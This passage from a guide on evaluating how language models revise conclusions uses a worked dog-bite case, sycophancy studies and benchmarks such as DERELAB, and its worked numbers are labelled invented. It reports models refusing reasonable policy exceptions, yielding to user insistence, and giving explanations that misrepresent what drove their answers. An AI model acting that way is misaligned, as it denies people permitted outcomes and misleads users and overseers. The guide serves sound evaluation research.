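| 3. Reorder and reword the facts | The answers change although the meaning has not | The answers stay the same |
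| 4. Replace the new fact with an irrelevant one of similar length and tone | The irrelevant fact causes the same shift | The shift disappears |
| 5. Ask for the ground and check it | The input lacks the fact, the law gives it no weight, or the answer contradicts the reasoning | The fact is in the input and the law makes it matter |
| 6. Try the ground on similar cases | The model ignores it where it applies equally | The model applies it wherever it is relevant |

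Steps 1 to 4 show what changed the answer, but a bad reason can change it as reliably as a good one, so only step 5 can show that a revision was proper.

Here is a pair to take through all six steps. The prompt states that a dog's owner is liable for a bite unless the injured person provoked the dog or was trespassing, and that there are no other exceptions. Mia's dog bit Omar, a courier, who was delivering a parcel she had ordered and had not provoked the dog. The second input adds that two months earlier Omar had written to Mia to complain that the dog was dangerous. The letter establishes neither exception, so a change of answer is forbidden, yet the model answers "liable" to the first input and "not liable" to the second. The evaluator then runs several versions 50 times each, with these invented results:

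| Version | "Liable" answers out of 50 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original facts | 46 |
| Letter about the dog added | 17 |
| Letter deleted | 45 |
| Letter restored | 18 |
| Letter moved to the start of the facts | 20 |
| Letter complains about a broken doorbell instead | 44 |
| No letter, but Omar had seen the dog bite another courier | 19 |

### Repeating each input unchanged

Language models usually generate their output partly at random. Suppose a model's answer to a question is "yes" 70% of the time. Two independent runs produce "yes" then "no" with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and "no" then "yes" with the same probability, so the two answers differ in 42% of pairs. An evaluator who ran the question once without the new fact and once with it would therefore see a reversal 42% of the time even if the fact had no effect. In general, if the probability of "yes" is p, the answers differ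 with probability 2p(1 − p).

The evaluator should therefore compare the share of runs that give each answer. In the dog case, "liable" falls from 92% of runs to 34%, far more than chance would explain. Comparing just one run from each set can also miss a real effect, since with these shares about 37% of such pairs would show no reversal.

Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models as graders and found that this cut the rate at which repeated verdicts flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rounding differences and the way servers batch requests probably cause the remaining variation.

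Models' answers are less stable on hard legal questions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They had a model summarise the facts and the best arguments for each side, then asked three other models who should win, running each question 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose temperature users could not lower, did so on 14 of 50 questions.

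A legal expert compared opposite answers that a model had given to the same question and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave different weight to the same interests, which suggests that the questions were close. Much of the variation still seems to come from the model and not from the law, because the three models tested mostly gave inconsistent answers to different questions. Only 24 questions drew inconsistent answers from all three, compared with about 12 expected if the models' instability had been unrelated.

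More recent models can be steadier. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports repeated GPT-5 appraisals of two papers on microbes and cancer, in which 92.3% of the model's 480 responses were stable. On several questions, GPT-5 alternated between the experts' consensus and the view of one dissenting expert.

If both inputs in a pair get a similar mix of answers, the evaluator should record instability rather than an unwarranted reversal. On a close question, each answer may be defensible, and the mistake is then to present either as settled. Even perfect stability is little evidence that an answer is correct. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports that models selected the same genes from a dataset on almost every run, sometimes with no overlap with the correct set.

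### Removing, reordering and replacing the new fact

Deleting the letter from the second input should give exactly the first input. If the mix of answers does not return to what it was for the first input, the evaluator may have accidentally changed something else, such as the formatting or the wording of the question. The provider may also have changed the model. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a test of rules with nested exceptions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% on one set in March and 98.5% in April under the same model name. An evaluator who ran the first input in March and the second in April could mistake such a change for an effect of the new fact, so it is best to alternate the two versions within a short period.

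Each deletion needs a fresh conversation. Telling the model in the same conversation to disregard the letter instead tests whether it can reinstate a conclusion after a retraction.

Moving the letter to the start of the facts should make no difference, because the text still dates it to two months before the bite. The count of 20 is close enough to 17 that the difference could be chance. Order does affect some systems. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) found that the quality of simulated judgments depended on how the researchers supplied and organised the information. The paper also noted that order effects are common in human legal decisions, but this does not justify them.

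Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found that even slight changes to the form of a question could reverse a model's conclusion. They asked GPT-4 and 14 open models whether insurance policies covered 138 described losses, using nine versions of the question. Some versions changed the order of the options, such as "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", and others negated the question.

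The most relevant study on rewording the facts themselves is *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024), which collected 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems. Three quarters of the problems asked whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a defeasible conclusion. If a model gets a share θ of a problem's wordings right, the chance that it gets one of two wordings right and the other wrong is 2θ(1 − θ), the same formula as for repeated runs.

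Overall accuracy doesn't show this variation. A model with 80% accuracy might solve four problems in five however they are worded, in which case paraphrasing causes none of its errors. Or it might solve every problem in four wordings out of five, in which case two wordings of the same problem give different results 32% of the time. RoBERTa, an early language model that the researchers trained for the task, fell between these extremes, with results that differed between two wordings in 8% to 13% of cases, depending on the set of defeasible problems. On three of the study's four datasets, it was less consistent on human paraphrases than on machine-generated ones, so testing only with machine-generated paraphrases may underestimate the inconsistency.

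Srikanth and colleagues accepted paraphrases that added small details, as long as the answer stayed the same. "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". A legal test needs a stricter standard, as the example of the smuggled parcel showed.

The doorbell letter tests whether any complaint from Omar would have had the same effect. It matches the original letter in length, date and tone, and leaves out only the danger. The count of "liable" answers returns to 44 out of 50, so the longer prompt and the hostile tone did not cause the shift. If the count had stayed near 17, the model would have been reacting to something with no legal weight. Molfetta and colleagues exploited this weakness by including tangential details among their misleading changes to legal texts.

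### Checking the ground the model gives

The evaluator now asks the model to name the fact and the rule that decide the case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 28 of the 33 "not liable" answers to the version with the letter, the model's reason is that Omar knew the dog was dangerous and accepted the risk. In three, its reason is that the letter provoked the dog. In the other two, the model reasons that Mia is liable and then answers "not liable".

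The last two are errors whatever the law is, because the answer does not follow from the reasoning. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that this mismatch is common in its models' output. The three answers about provocation apply a real exception that the facts do not support, since a letter to Mia cannot provoke her dog.

The other 28 rely on a fact that is in the input, but the prompt allows no exception for accepting a risk. Many legal systems have such a defence, so the model may have applied law from its training data instead of the rule in the prompt. If the prompt had listed that defence, the same counts could have pointed to proper revision.

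Step 6 tests whether knowledge of the danger is what changes the answer. If it is, the model should respond the same way when Omar learned of the danger by seeing the dog bite someone else. It does, answering "liable" 19 times, so the stated ground is probably accurate. The evaluator can then report the specific error, which is that the model adds an exception the prompt rules out. If the count had stayed near 46, the stated ground would not have explained the reversal, and the evaluator would have had to look for another cause, such as the word "dangerous".

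This test is necessary because a model's explanation is only a partly reliable guide to its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed five other models a question and the studied model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a similar question. When the predictors also saw the studied model's explanation, they made 11% to 37% fewer errors, depending on which of 18 models was being studied. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors predicted the wrong answer.

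In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per question, so some mismatches may be random. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of explanations should not rely on single runs.

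Correctly naming a legal authority is even weaker evidence. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case the same and changed which authority the model had to apply, for example by replacing one article of the European Convention on Human Rights with another. When told to name the authority, seven open models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. In the main human rights test, the verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, compared with 13.8% to 23.3% when the researchers only reworded the question.

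Two articles can lead to the same result, so a fairer comparison uses cases in which the correct answers differ. In a test on confidentiality agreements, where the "authority" was a contractual obligation, the models changed their verdicts in only 50.0% to 66.7% of the 12 such cases. The samples are small, but they show why a correct citation cannot replace the test on similar cases.

Another way to test a stated reason is to ask the model what change to the input would switch its answer, then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this method, which can mislead when there are several reasons and each is enough to produce the answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing fails because their assets are too high. They also own a suitable home, which disqualifies them too,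 so the stated reason is true even though reducing their assets would not change the result.

This is common under rules that list separate grounds for refusal. In six of Arunkumar's seven rule systems, at least 95% of refusals with more than one correct reason would have stood if any one of those reasons were removed. So before removing a ground, the evaluator should remove every other fact that is enough to produce the same answer. If Omar had also been trespassing, a model would be right to still answer "not liable" without the letter.

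### Separating evidence from insistence

The second input sometimes contains a person's opinion, with or without a new fact. The model may then reverse its answer out of sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's view without good reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees without offering new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer when it receives relevant evidence.

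They measured both on four datasets of factual and numerical questions. To apply pressure, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. To provide evidence, they gave the model a reference note or presented the same text as the user's opinion.

| Model | Abandoned a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the same text as the user's view |
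|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

These small models gave too much weight to users who offered only an opinion. When a user offered the same evidence as a reference note, the models gave it less weight than they gave the note. Training the models to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. On one dataset, it reduced Llama 3.1's yielding to pressure by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the model's updating from reference notes by 53.7 points.

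Ma and colleagues need an answer key to tell the two kinds of reversal apart. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes judging a revision by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer is true. This standard needs no answer key and is the right one for defeasible conclusions.

The experiments included much stronger models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Opus 5 hardly distinguished between an unsupported opinion and a credible source, though it would look better than Sonnet 5 on a test for sycophancy alone. Telling the models that only an independent grader would see their answers made little difference, which suggests that they were not simply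 trying to please the user.

To find out how much of a reversal comes from insistence, the evaluator can vary evidence and pressure separately. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, do this with four versions of each scenario. In the dog case, the evidence could be that Omar had hit the dog with a stick, which is provocation. The pressure could be a message from Mia's insurer insisting that she is not liable. The matching controls are an irrelevant fact about Omar and a neutral message from the insurer. This table gives invented shares of "not liable" answers:

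| | Neutral message | Insurer insists |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact | 8% | 30% |
| Omar hit the dog | 90% | 96% |

The effect of evidence is the average difference between the rows, (82 + 66) / 2 = 74 percentage points. The effect of insistence is the average difference between the columns, (22 + 6) / 2 = 14 points. An evaluator who compared only the first and last cells would see a rise from 8% to 96% but could not tell that insistence alone can change the model's answer.

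The neutral message has to be neutral because its wording can change the measured effect of pressure. When Guo and Cui used a control message that also encouraged careful attention to evidence, the effect on Qwen3-8B's choices went from slightly positive to negative. The form of the answer also mattered. Across 36 scenarios, the same model responded more to evidence than to pressure when it chose whether to support a claim, but more to pressure when it recommended an action. Guo and Cui also warn that a model can cite the evidence as its reason when something else helped change its answer, so asking it why it changed cannot replace the four versions.

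A user's opinion can still be evidence, since people are sometimes right. *BASIL* (2025) measures how much a model should move by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own probabilities. Suppose a model thinks there is a 20% chance that Omar provoked the dog. It estimates that a user would say so in 60% of cases where it was true and 30% where it was false. After the user says so, the probability should be

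(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 0.33.

The model's own estimates justify a rise to 33%. If the model instead moves to 70%, it has given the opinion too much weight.

### When further thought changes the answer

A reasoner can also have good reason to change its mind without new information. In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, Pollock calls this synchronic defeasibility, while diachronic defeasibility depends on new information. He calls a conclusion justified if it survives all the arguments the reasoner has built so far, and warranted if it would survive every argument that anyone could build from the same information, so a conclusion can be justified at one moment without being warranted.

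Suppose another version of the file mentions, among many other events, that Mia had told Omar's firm to stay off her land. In a short reasoning run, the AI finds a bite and no provocation, and concludes that Mia is liable. In a longer run, it connects the instruction with the exception for trespassing and concludes that she is not. The second conclusion is right and the change is proper, even though both runs had the same facts. The short run stopped before reaching the argument that defeats its conclusion, but every step in it may have been sound.

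When short and long runs disagree, the evaluator should repeat both and look for an argument that appears only in the long ones. The evaluator checks any such argument like any other ground, and can also add it to the short prompt without adding any facts. If the model then changes its answer, the short run was probably missing that argument. If the long runs only weigh the same considerations differently, the disagreement is instability. If they depend on a fact the model invented, it is an error.

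The answer with longer reasoning isn't always better. On the cases under China's older statutes, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.406 at its low reasoning setting and 0.329 at its maximum. The evaluator should use the same setting for both inputs in a pair, because extra reasoning on one of them may cause a reversal that looks like an effect of the new fact.

Pollock adds that an agent may never reach a point where no further argument could change its conclusion, so it must act on what is justified so far. When a model has little time to reason, a wrong answer may therefore be due more to that limit than to a defect in its reasoning, and the evaluator should report the limit along with the result.

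This also complicates the test for yielding. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be yielding to the user, or it may have rechecked its reasoning and found a real mistake. To tell which, the evaluator can run the original question at a higher reasoning setting without expressing doubt. If the model reaches the new answer by the same sound argument, the user's doubt probably only prompted it to recheck.

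## Testing whether the model revises when it should

An evaluator who examines only reversals will never find a missed revision, because the model gives the same answer before and after it receives a fact that should have changed that answer.

Scoring can also hide missed revisions. A model that ignores its input passes every pair where the answer must not change, so it still scores 90% even if ten of 100 pairs require a change.

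Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, dealt with this problem in an early benchmark called Belief-R. They scored the two kinds of problem separately and averaged the results:

score = ½ × (accuracy where the conclusion should change + accuracy where it should stay).

In one problem, a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and she has one. The researchers then add that she will study late if the library stays open. The expected answer changes from "she will" to "she may or may not", because the library might close. If they add instead that she will study late if she has textbooks to read, the answer stays the same. A model that never revises gets 0% on problems where the answer should change and 100% on problems where it should stay the same, so its average score is 50%.

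The best of about 30 models scored around 50%, no better than a model that never revises. The small model that *ArgGYM* trained scored 49.9% before training and 49.6% after.

The wording of the question may explain some of these failures. Wilie and colleagues asked what "necessarily had to follow" from the premises. If having an essay is enough to keep her in the library late, and she has one, it necessarily follows that she will study late. People tend to withdraw this conclusion because they take the sentence about opening hours as a hint that the library might be closed. A model that keeps the conclusion may be answering the literal question correctly, so an evaluator should ask what it is reasonable to conclude.

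### Building a sequence of updates

A test for missed revisions can follow one case through several updates. Suppose a shop normally refunds anything a customer returns within 30 days. It does not refund earrings, unless they were faulty when the shop sold them, and it has no other rules. The evaluator adds one fact at a time and asks after each whether Priya should get a refund. The last three columns show how three faulty models would answer.

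| Fact added | Correct answer | Model that never changes | Model that changes every time | Model that never restores a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya returned an item after 10 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The item is a pair of earrings | No | Yes | No | No |
| She paid by card | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The clasp was broken when the shop sold them | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The faulty models get two, two and three of the four answers right, so the evaluator should look at the pattern of answers as well as the total. The irrelevant fact about the card reveals which model changes its answer every time, and the broken clasp reveals which one can't reinstate a conclusion.

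The evaluator should vary the order of the facts, as with Sam's contract, and ask some questions the other way round, such as whether the shop may refuse the refund. This reverses the correct answers to those questions and so reveals whether a model just tends to answer "yes".

After the earrings appear, the evaluator can ask about a scarf that another customer returned after 10 days. The shop should still refund it, because an exception for earrings leaves the general rule in place. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) found in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* that seven open models often failed to keep a general rule after learning of an exception. After a model agreed that "Birds fly" was true, they told it that penguins don't fly and asked again. Agreement fell in every model, and in four of them it fell to zero on one of the two datasets. It also fell after irrelevant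 facts, such as that lions have manes.

The model's answers can depend on whether the updates arrive in one conversation or in separate prompts, because in a conversation it can see its earlier answers and may stick to them. If it answers "yes" about the earrings in a conversation but "no" in a fresh prompt with the same facts, it is probably sticking to its earlier answer. If it answers "yes" in both, it has probably misunderstood the exception.

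### How DERELAB generates and labels its conversations

*DERELAB*, published in August 2026, is the most detailed test of this kind. It contains 900 software-generated conversations with 18,390 questions. In the default-reasoning conversations, general rules form a chain in which one property normally implies another. In the inheritance conversations, members inherit properties from their classes, as sparrows inherit flight from birds.

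In a conversation, the model might be told that tools are generally made of titanium and that the Zibber is a tool, then asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium. It answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and answers again after each update. In default reasoning, it also has to label each update as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect.

A program computes the expected answers, using rules adapted from a 1990 theory of inheritance by Horty, Thomason and Touretzky:

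- A direct statement about the subject overrides anything it inherits.
- Information about a more specific class overrides information about a more general one.
- A conclusion passes along a chain of defaults unless something blocks it.
- If two classes conflict and neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown".

The program applies these rules again after every update. It then labels the update's effect by comparing the results before and after, so nobody has to label individual questions by hand.

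"Zibber" is an invented word, like all the names in the main test. With real words, a model could ignore the premises and answer from memory, for example that penguins can't fly. To check whether the invented names affected the results, the researchers gave seven models the same problems with real names. Accuracy barely changed in default reasoning. But when the classes formed a branching tree, all seven models did better with real names, and Gemma-4-12B's accuracy rose from 66% to 90%. The researchers conclude that the invented names don't explain their results, which seems right for default reasoning but doubtful for the trees.

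### Measuring resistance to unwelcome evidence

The researchers wanted to know whether models show confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what they already believe and resist evidence against it. They sorted the updates into five conditions according to the model's previous answer, regardless of whether that answer was correct.

| Model's previous answer | Update | What the condition tests |
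|---|---|---|
| Yes | Supports the conclusion | Whether the model accepts welcome evidence |
| Yes | Defeats the conclusion | Whether the model revises |
| No | Sounds negative but changes nothing | Whether negative wording misleads the model |
| No | Neutral and irrelevant | Whether a distraction changes the answer |
| Unknown | Supports or defeats the conclusion | Whether the model can settle on an answer |

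The main measure uses the two conditions in which the model had answered "yes":

bias gap = accuracy after supporting updates − accuracy after defeating updates.

The paper also gives an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a correct answer after supporting updates by the odds after defeating ones. This ratio can be misleading when accuracy is close to 100%. Gemma-4-31B's odds ratio is 18 and Llama-3.1-8B's is 2.8, although Gemma revised correctly after 91% of defeating updates and Llama after only 55%.

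None of the five conditions tests whether a model that has answered "no" changes its answer when given information that restores the conclusion. A model that always answered "yes" would have the largest possible gap, so a large gap doesn't show whether a model keeps its current answer despite evidence against it or just tends to answer "yes".

### What the models did

The next table gives results for seven of the ten model configurations. All the columns except the last are for default reasoning.

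| Model | Correct after supporting update | Correct after defeating update | Recognised defeating update as weakening | Correct after defeating update, inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% | 66.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% | 68.6% |
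| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 90.8% |

GPT-5.1 revised correctly after only 3.5% of defeating updates, a gap of 93.5 points. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of these updates as weakening the conclusion, but gave the expected new answer after only 20.3% of them. The researchers describe this as knowing without acting on the knowledge.

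Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, cut the gap in Qwen3-32B from 67 points to 0.8. Most of this was real improvement, since accuracy after defeating updates rose by 57 points, but the rest came from a drop of about 10 points in accuracy after supporting updates.

The models had to answer in a single word with no explanation, and only GPT-5-mini and one version of Qwen3-32B could reason first. GPT-5.1's 3.5% therefore measures its immediate answers. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since, so the figure is weak evidence of how its current models behave when they can reason first.

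The test also included irrelevant updates, such as a fact about a neighbouring branch of the tree. On the easier trees, Llama-3.1-8B changed to a wrong answer after 36% of these updates, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, did so after 4%. But their accuracy after the updates was similar, at 48% for Llama and 45% for Gemma, because Gemma mostly kept answers that were already wrong. An evaluator who penalised only reversals would still rate Gemma far higher.

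### Whether the models really failed to revise

In the standard test, models answered the main question before describing the update's effect. The researchers reversed this order for six models. The bias gap stayed about the same or grew, and Gemma-4-MoE, which had shown no gap, developed one of 26 points. But Gemma-4-31B's success at recognising weakening updates fell from 97% to 26%. In the standard order, answering "no" first may have made the model more likely to say that the update weakened the conclusion. The retest did not include either GPT model, so GPT-5-mini's 95.4% may also depend on question order.

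A more basic problem is that the right answer after a defeating update can be unclear. Suppose the update makes the Zibber an exception to the rule about titanium. Some readers will infer that the Zibber is made of something else and answer "no", while others will infer only that the rule is no evidence of what the Zibber is made of and answer "unknown". "Unknown" is reasonable, as it is with any undercutting defeater, but the expected answer is "no".

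Under the instructions for inheritance problems, the model was to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks the property and "unknown" if it cannot tell. The instructions for default reasoning problems only listed the three possible answers. After updates that defeated the earlier conclusion, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 99.7% on inheritance and 20.3% on default reasoning. The instructions may not be the whole cause, because the two kinds of problem differ in other ways.

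Another figure suggests that GPT-5-mini often answered "unknown". In default reasoning, it kept its initial answer to the end in only 2% of the cases where the correct answer had changed. A model that kept repeating "yes" should have a much higher rate. The paper describes models like GPT-5-mini as still answering "yes", but the published accuracy figures count both "yes" and "unknown" as wrong. If GPT-5-mini mostly switched to "unknown", it did revise, and its description of the updates as weakening was consistent with its answers. GPT-5.1 more clearly failed to revise, because it kept its initial answer 43% of the time.

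*Belief-R* has the opposite convention, since the expected answer after a defeater is "may or may not". A model that always responded to exceptions with "unknown" would do well on that part of *Belief-R* and badly on the corresponding part of *DERELAB*. To avoid this, an evaluator should define the answers in the prompt and count a missed revision only when the model repeats its old answer, because switching to the wrong new answer is a different mistake. *DeltaLogic* (2026), which makes small changes to the premises of logic problems, separates these failures in small models. Some kept their old answers, while others gave uncertain answers even when the new premises settled the question.

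The evaluator can also ask for a probability, which removes the choice between "no" and "unknown" and shows partial revisions. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) did this with estimates of patients' risk. Neutral information left the estimates unchanged across 4,545 updates, and repeating known information changed them in only about 3% of cases. Evidence that a patient's breathing was improving or worsening had much larger effects. But when the evidence was strong, bad news moved the estimates further than good news, even after adjusting for how much room they had to move in each direction. A doctor may have good reason to treat a patient sooner after bad news, but the probability should still be accurate.

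### Step-by-step reasoning about defaults

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning with generics, which are general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". In one pattern, the premises are that heavy blocks are located on the table, that blocks A and B are both heavy, and that A is not on the table. The model should still infer that B is on the table, because A's exception has no bearing on B. Extended thinking helped Qwen3-32B, but asking older models to reason step by step often made their answers worse.

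On 15 uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5% of the time and GPT-4 93.5%. The researchers then used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. Among the models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points. GPT-4 lost almost 13 points and Llama 2 Chat 70B lost 42, while one version of GPT-4o gained 17.

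Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers and found four common mistakes. The models treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly", demanded deductive proof, rejected generics because of statistics, or reached conclusions that conflicted with their own reasoning. The researchers suggest that the prompts either caused overthinking or exposed a poor grasp of defaults that short answers had hidden.

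The study included no models trained to reason at length, so it doesn't show that reasoning harms current systems. Its problems also needed only one step of inference, whereas the models in *DERELAB* had to keep track of many updates. The study does show that an evaluator should compare results with and without written reasoning, and read some of the reasoning when the results differ.

High scores on these patterns can also come from a habit of saying "yes". The researchers asked three versions of a simple question:

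| Premises | Question | Correct answer | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute, Chuck is a cat | Can we reasonably infer that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Cats are cute, Chuck is a cat | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | No | 25.1% |
| All cats are cute, Chuck is a cat | Does it deductively follow that Chuck is cute? | Yes | 74.8% |

The models answered "yes" between 75% and 81% of the time on average, whichever question they got. A model like this will seem good at drawing default conclusions, but it may keep answering "yes" after it is given a defeater.

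Neither study compared the models with people. Kirkpatrick and Sterken marked answers against the judgements of experts in default reasoning, and cite experiments in which people reasoned differently. For example, people often hesitate to apply a default to something they know breaks another default. If most careful readers would hesitate too, an evaluator should be slow to call a hesitant answer from the model an error.

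### Applying a policy where people would make an exception

Real policies seldom list every exception, so a model may stick to a rule when most people would make an exception. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) tested 303 people in the United States and 13 models, including OpenAI's o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on ten everyday policies. Each policy came with six violations, most of which differed in severity.

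In one case, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake but not to pay more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. About 92% of participants would buy it, while the models almost always refused. In another, a company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that arrived torn. About 73% of people would accept the return, but the models usually refused. People also considered the size of the violation. About 91% refused a delivery 15 miles outside a company's area and 40% refused one 0.01 miles outside, while most models refused both.

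Asking models to reason from an ethical theory made little difference, and chain-of-thought prompting only slightly reduced GPT-4o-mini's average distance from the human refusal rates, from 45 to 41 percentage points. Training on people's answers helped more:

| Model | Average distance before training | After training on yes-or-no answers | After training on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 points | 29.3 points | 15.9 points |
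| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 points | 16.2 points | 21.9 points |

DiSorbo and colleagues' conclusion that explanations were critical holds only for GPT-4o, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with plain answers. Both models also moved closer to human judgement on policies they had not been trained on.

These results show that the models were stricter than most people, but not that every refusal was a mistake. Like the park attendant, the decision-maker may have no power to make exceptions. About 79% of participants would have approved welfare benefits for a family that earned one dollar more than the limit. An official who did that might be breaking the law, so an evaluator should not treat the majority's answer as correct. The researchers accept that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences.

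The torn shirt may not need an exception. If "original condition" means the condition the shirt was in when the customer received it, the customer is following the policy, and refusing the return would be misapplying the rule, not applying it too strictly.

Such a case becomes a fair test only if the evaluator specifies what staff are allowed to do. One version of the prompt could define "original condition" as undamaged and require staff to accept a return whenever the company caused the damage. Another could keep that definition but forbid staff from ever making exceptions. If the shirt was already torn when the company sent it, the model should accept the return in the first version and refuse it in the second. A model that refuses in both has failed to revise when it should have, and one that accepts in both has ignored the limit on its authority.

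## Scoring a set of checks and testing the checks themselves

To compare models, an evaluator has to combine the results of many pairs into a score. A badly chosen score may again count proper revisions as errors, even after the evaluator has sorted the pairs.

### Why one inconsistency rate misleads

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 pairs of inputs in which the second input adds a fact to the first. In 200 of them the fact is a true defeater, so the answer must change, and in the other 800 the answer must stay the same. A model reverses its answer on 150 of the 200 and on 40 of the 800.

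A plain invariance check counts every reversal as a failure, so it reports 190 failures in 1,000 pairs, or 19% inconsistency. But 150 of those 190 reversals, or 79%, were correct. Scoring the two groups separately gives

unwarranted reversals = 40 / 800 = 5%

missed revisions = 50 / 200 = 25%.

The separate rates show that the model's more common error is failing to change its answers when it should. A developer who saw only the 19% would think it changes them too readily. The next table compares this model with three other imaginary models.

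| Model | Reversals on the 200 | Reversals on the 800 | Plain inconsistency | Unwarranted reversals | Missed revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 150 | 40 | 19% | 5% | 25% |
| Reverses only when it shouldn't | 0 | 190 | 19% | 24% | 100% |
| Never reverses | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Makes no mistakes | 200 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The model that makes no mistakes has the worst plain rate of the four. The rate also depends on how many defeaters the test contains. If half of the 1,000 pairs had a defeater, the first model would score 40% without behaving any differently.

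These figures assume that all 150 correct reversals led to the right new answer. If 20 of them led to a wrong one, the evaluator should report those separately, because counting any change as a success would repeat the flaw in Chen and colleagues' change-alignment formula.

*Room to Reconsider* (2026) points out a similar gap in sycophancy research. Most studies count the correct answers a model abandons when a user challenges it, but not the wrong answers it corrects. The measured trade-off between the two also depends on how much the model may write before answering, so evaluators should hold reply length constant when comparing models.

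### Permitted changes, doubtful labels and margins of error

Pairs where a change is permitted should not count toward either error rate. For these pairs, the evaluator can report how often the model changed its answer, alongside how often its answer changes when the same input is run twice. If the two rates are similar, the changes are probably due to instability.

Some labels remain doubtful even after discussion. Suppose lawyers cannot agree whether the model should keep its conclusion in 30 of the 800 pairs, and the model reverses on 12 of those 30. Dropping the 30 pairs would hide the hardest cases, so it is better to calculate the error rates at both extremes. If the model was right on all 30, its rates are 3.6% for unwarranted reversals and 23.6% for missed revisions. If it was wrong on all 30, they are 5.1% and 31.2%.

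Each rate also needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which pairs ended up in the test. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.7% for unwarranted reversals and 19.5% to 31.4% for missed revisions. The second interval is wider because only 200 pairs test for missed revisions. Finding no errors in 100 pairs would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

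These intervals are too narrow if the pairs resemble each other. Suppose the 800 pairs come from 100 stories with eight edits each, and results within a story have a correlation of ρ = 0.3. With m edits per story, the evaluator divides the number of pairs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1.

The 800 pairs then carry about as much information as 258 independent ones, and the interval for unwarranted reversals widens to between 2.9% and 8.4%. Rerunning the same pairs reduces the randomness in each result but doesn't add new stories.

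### Asking experts to label a blind sample

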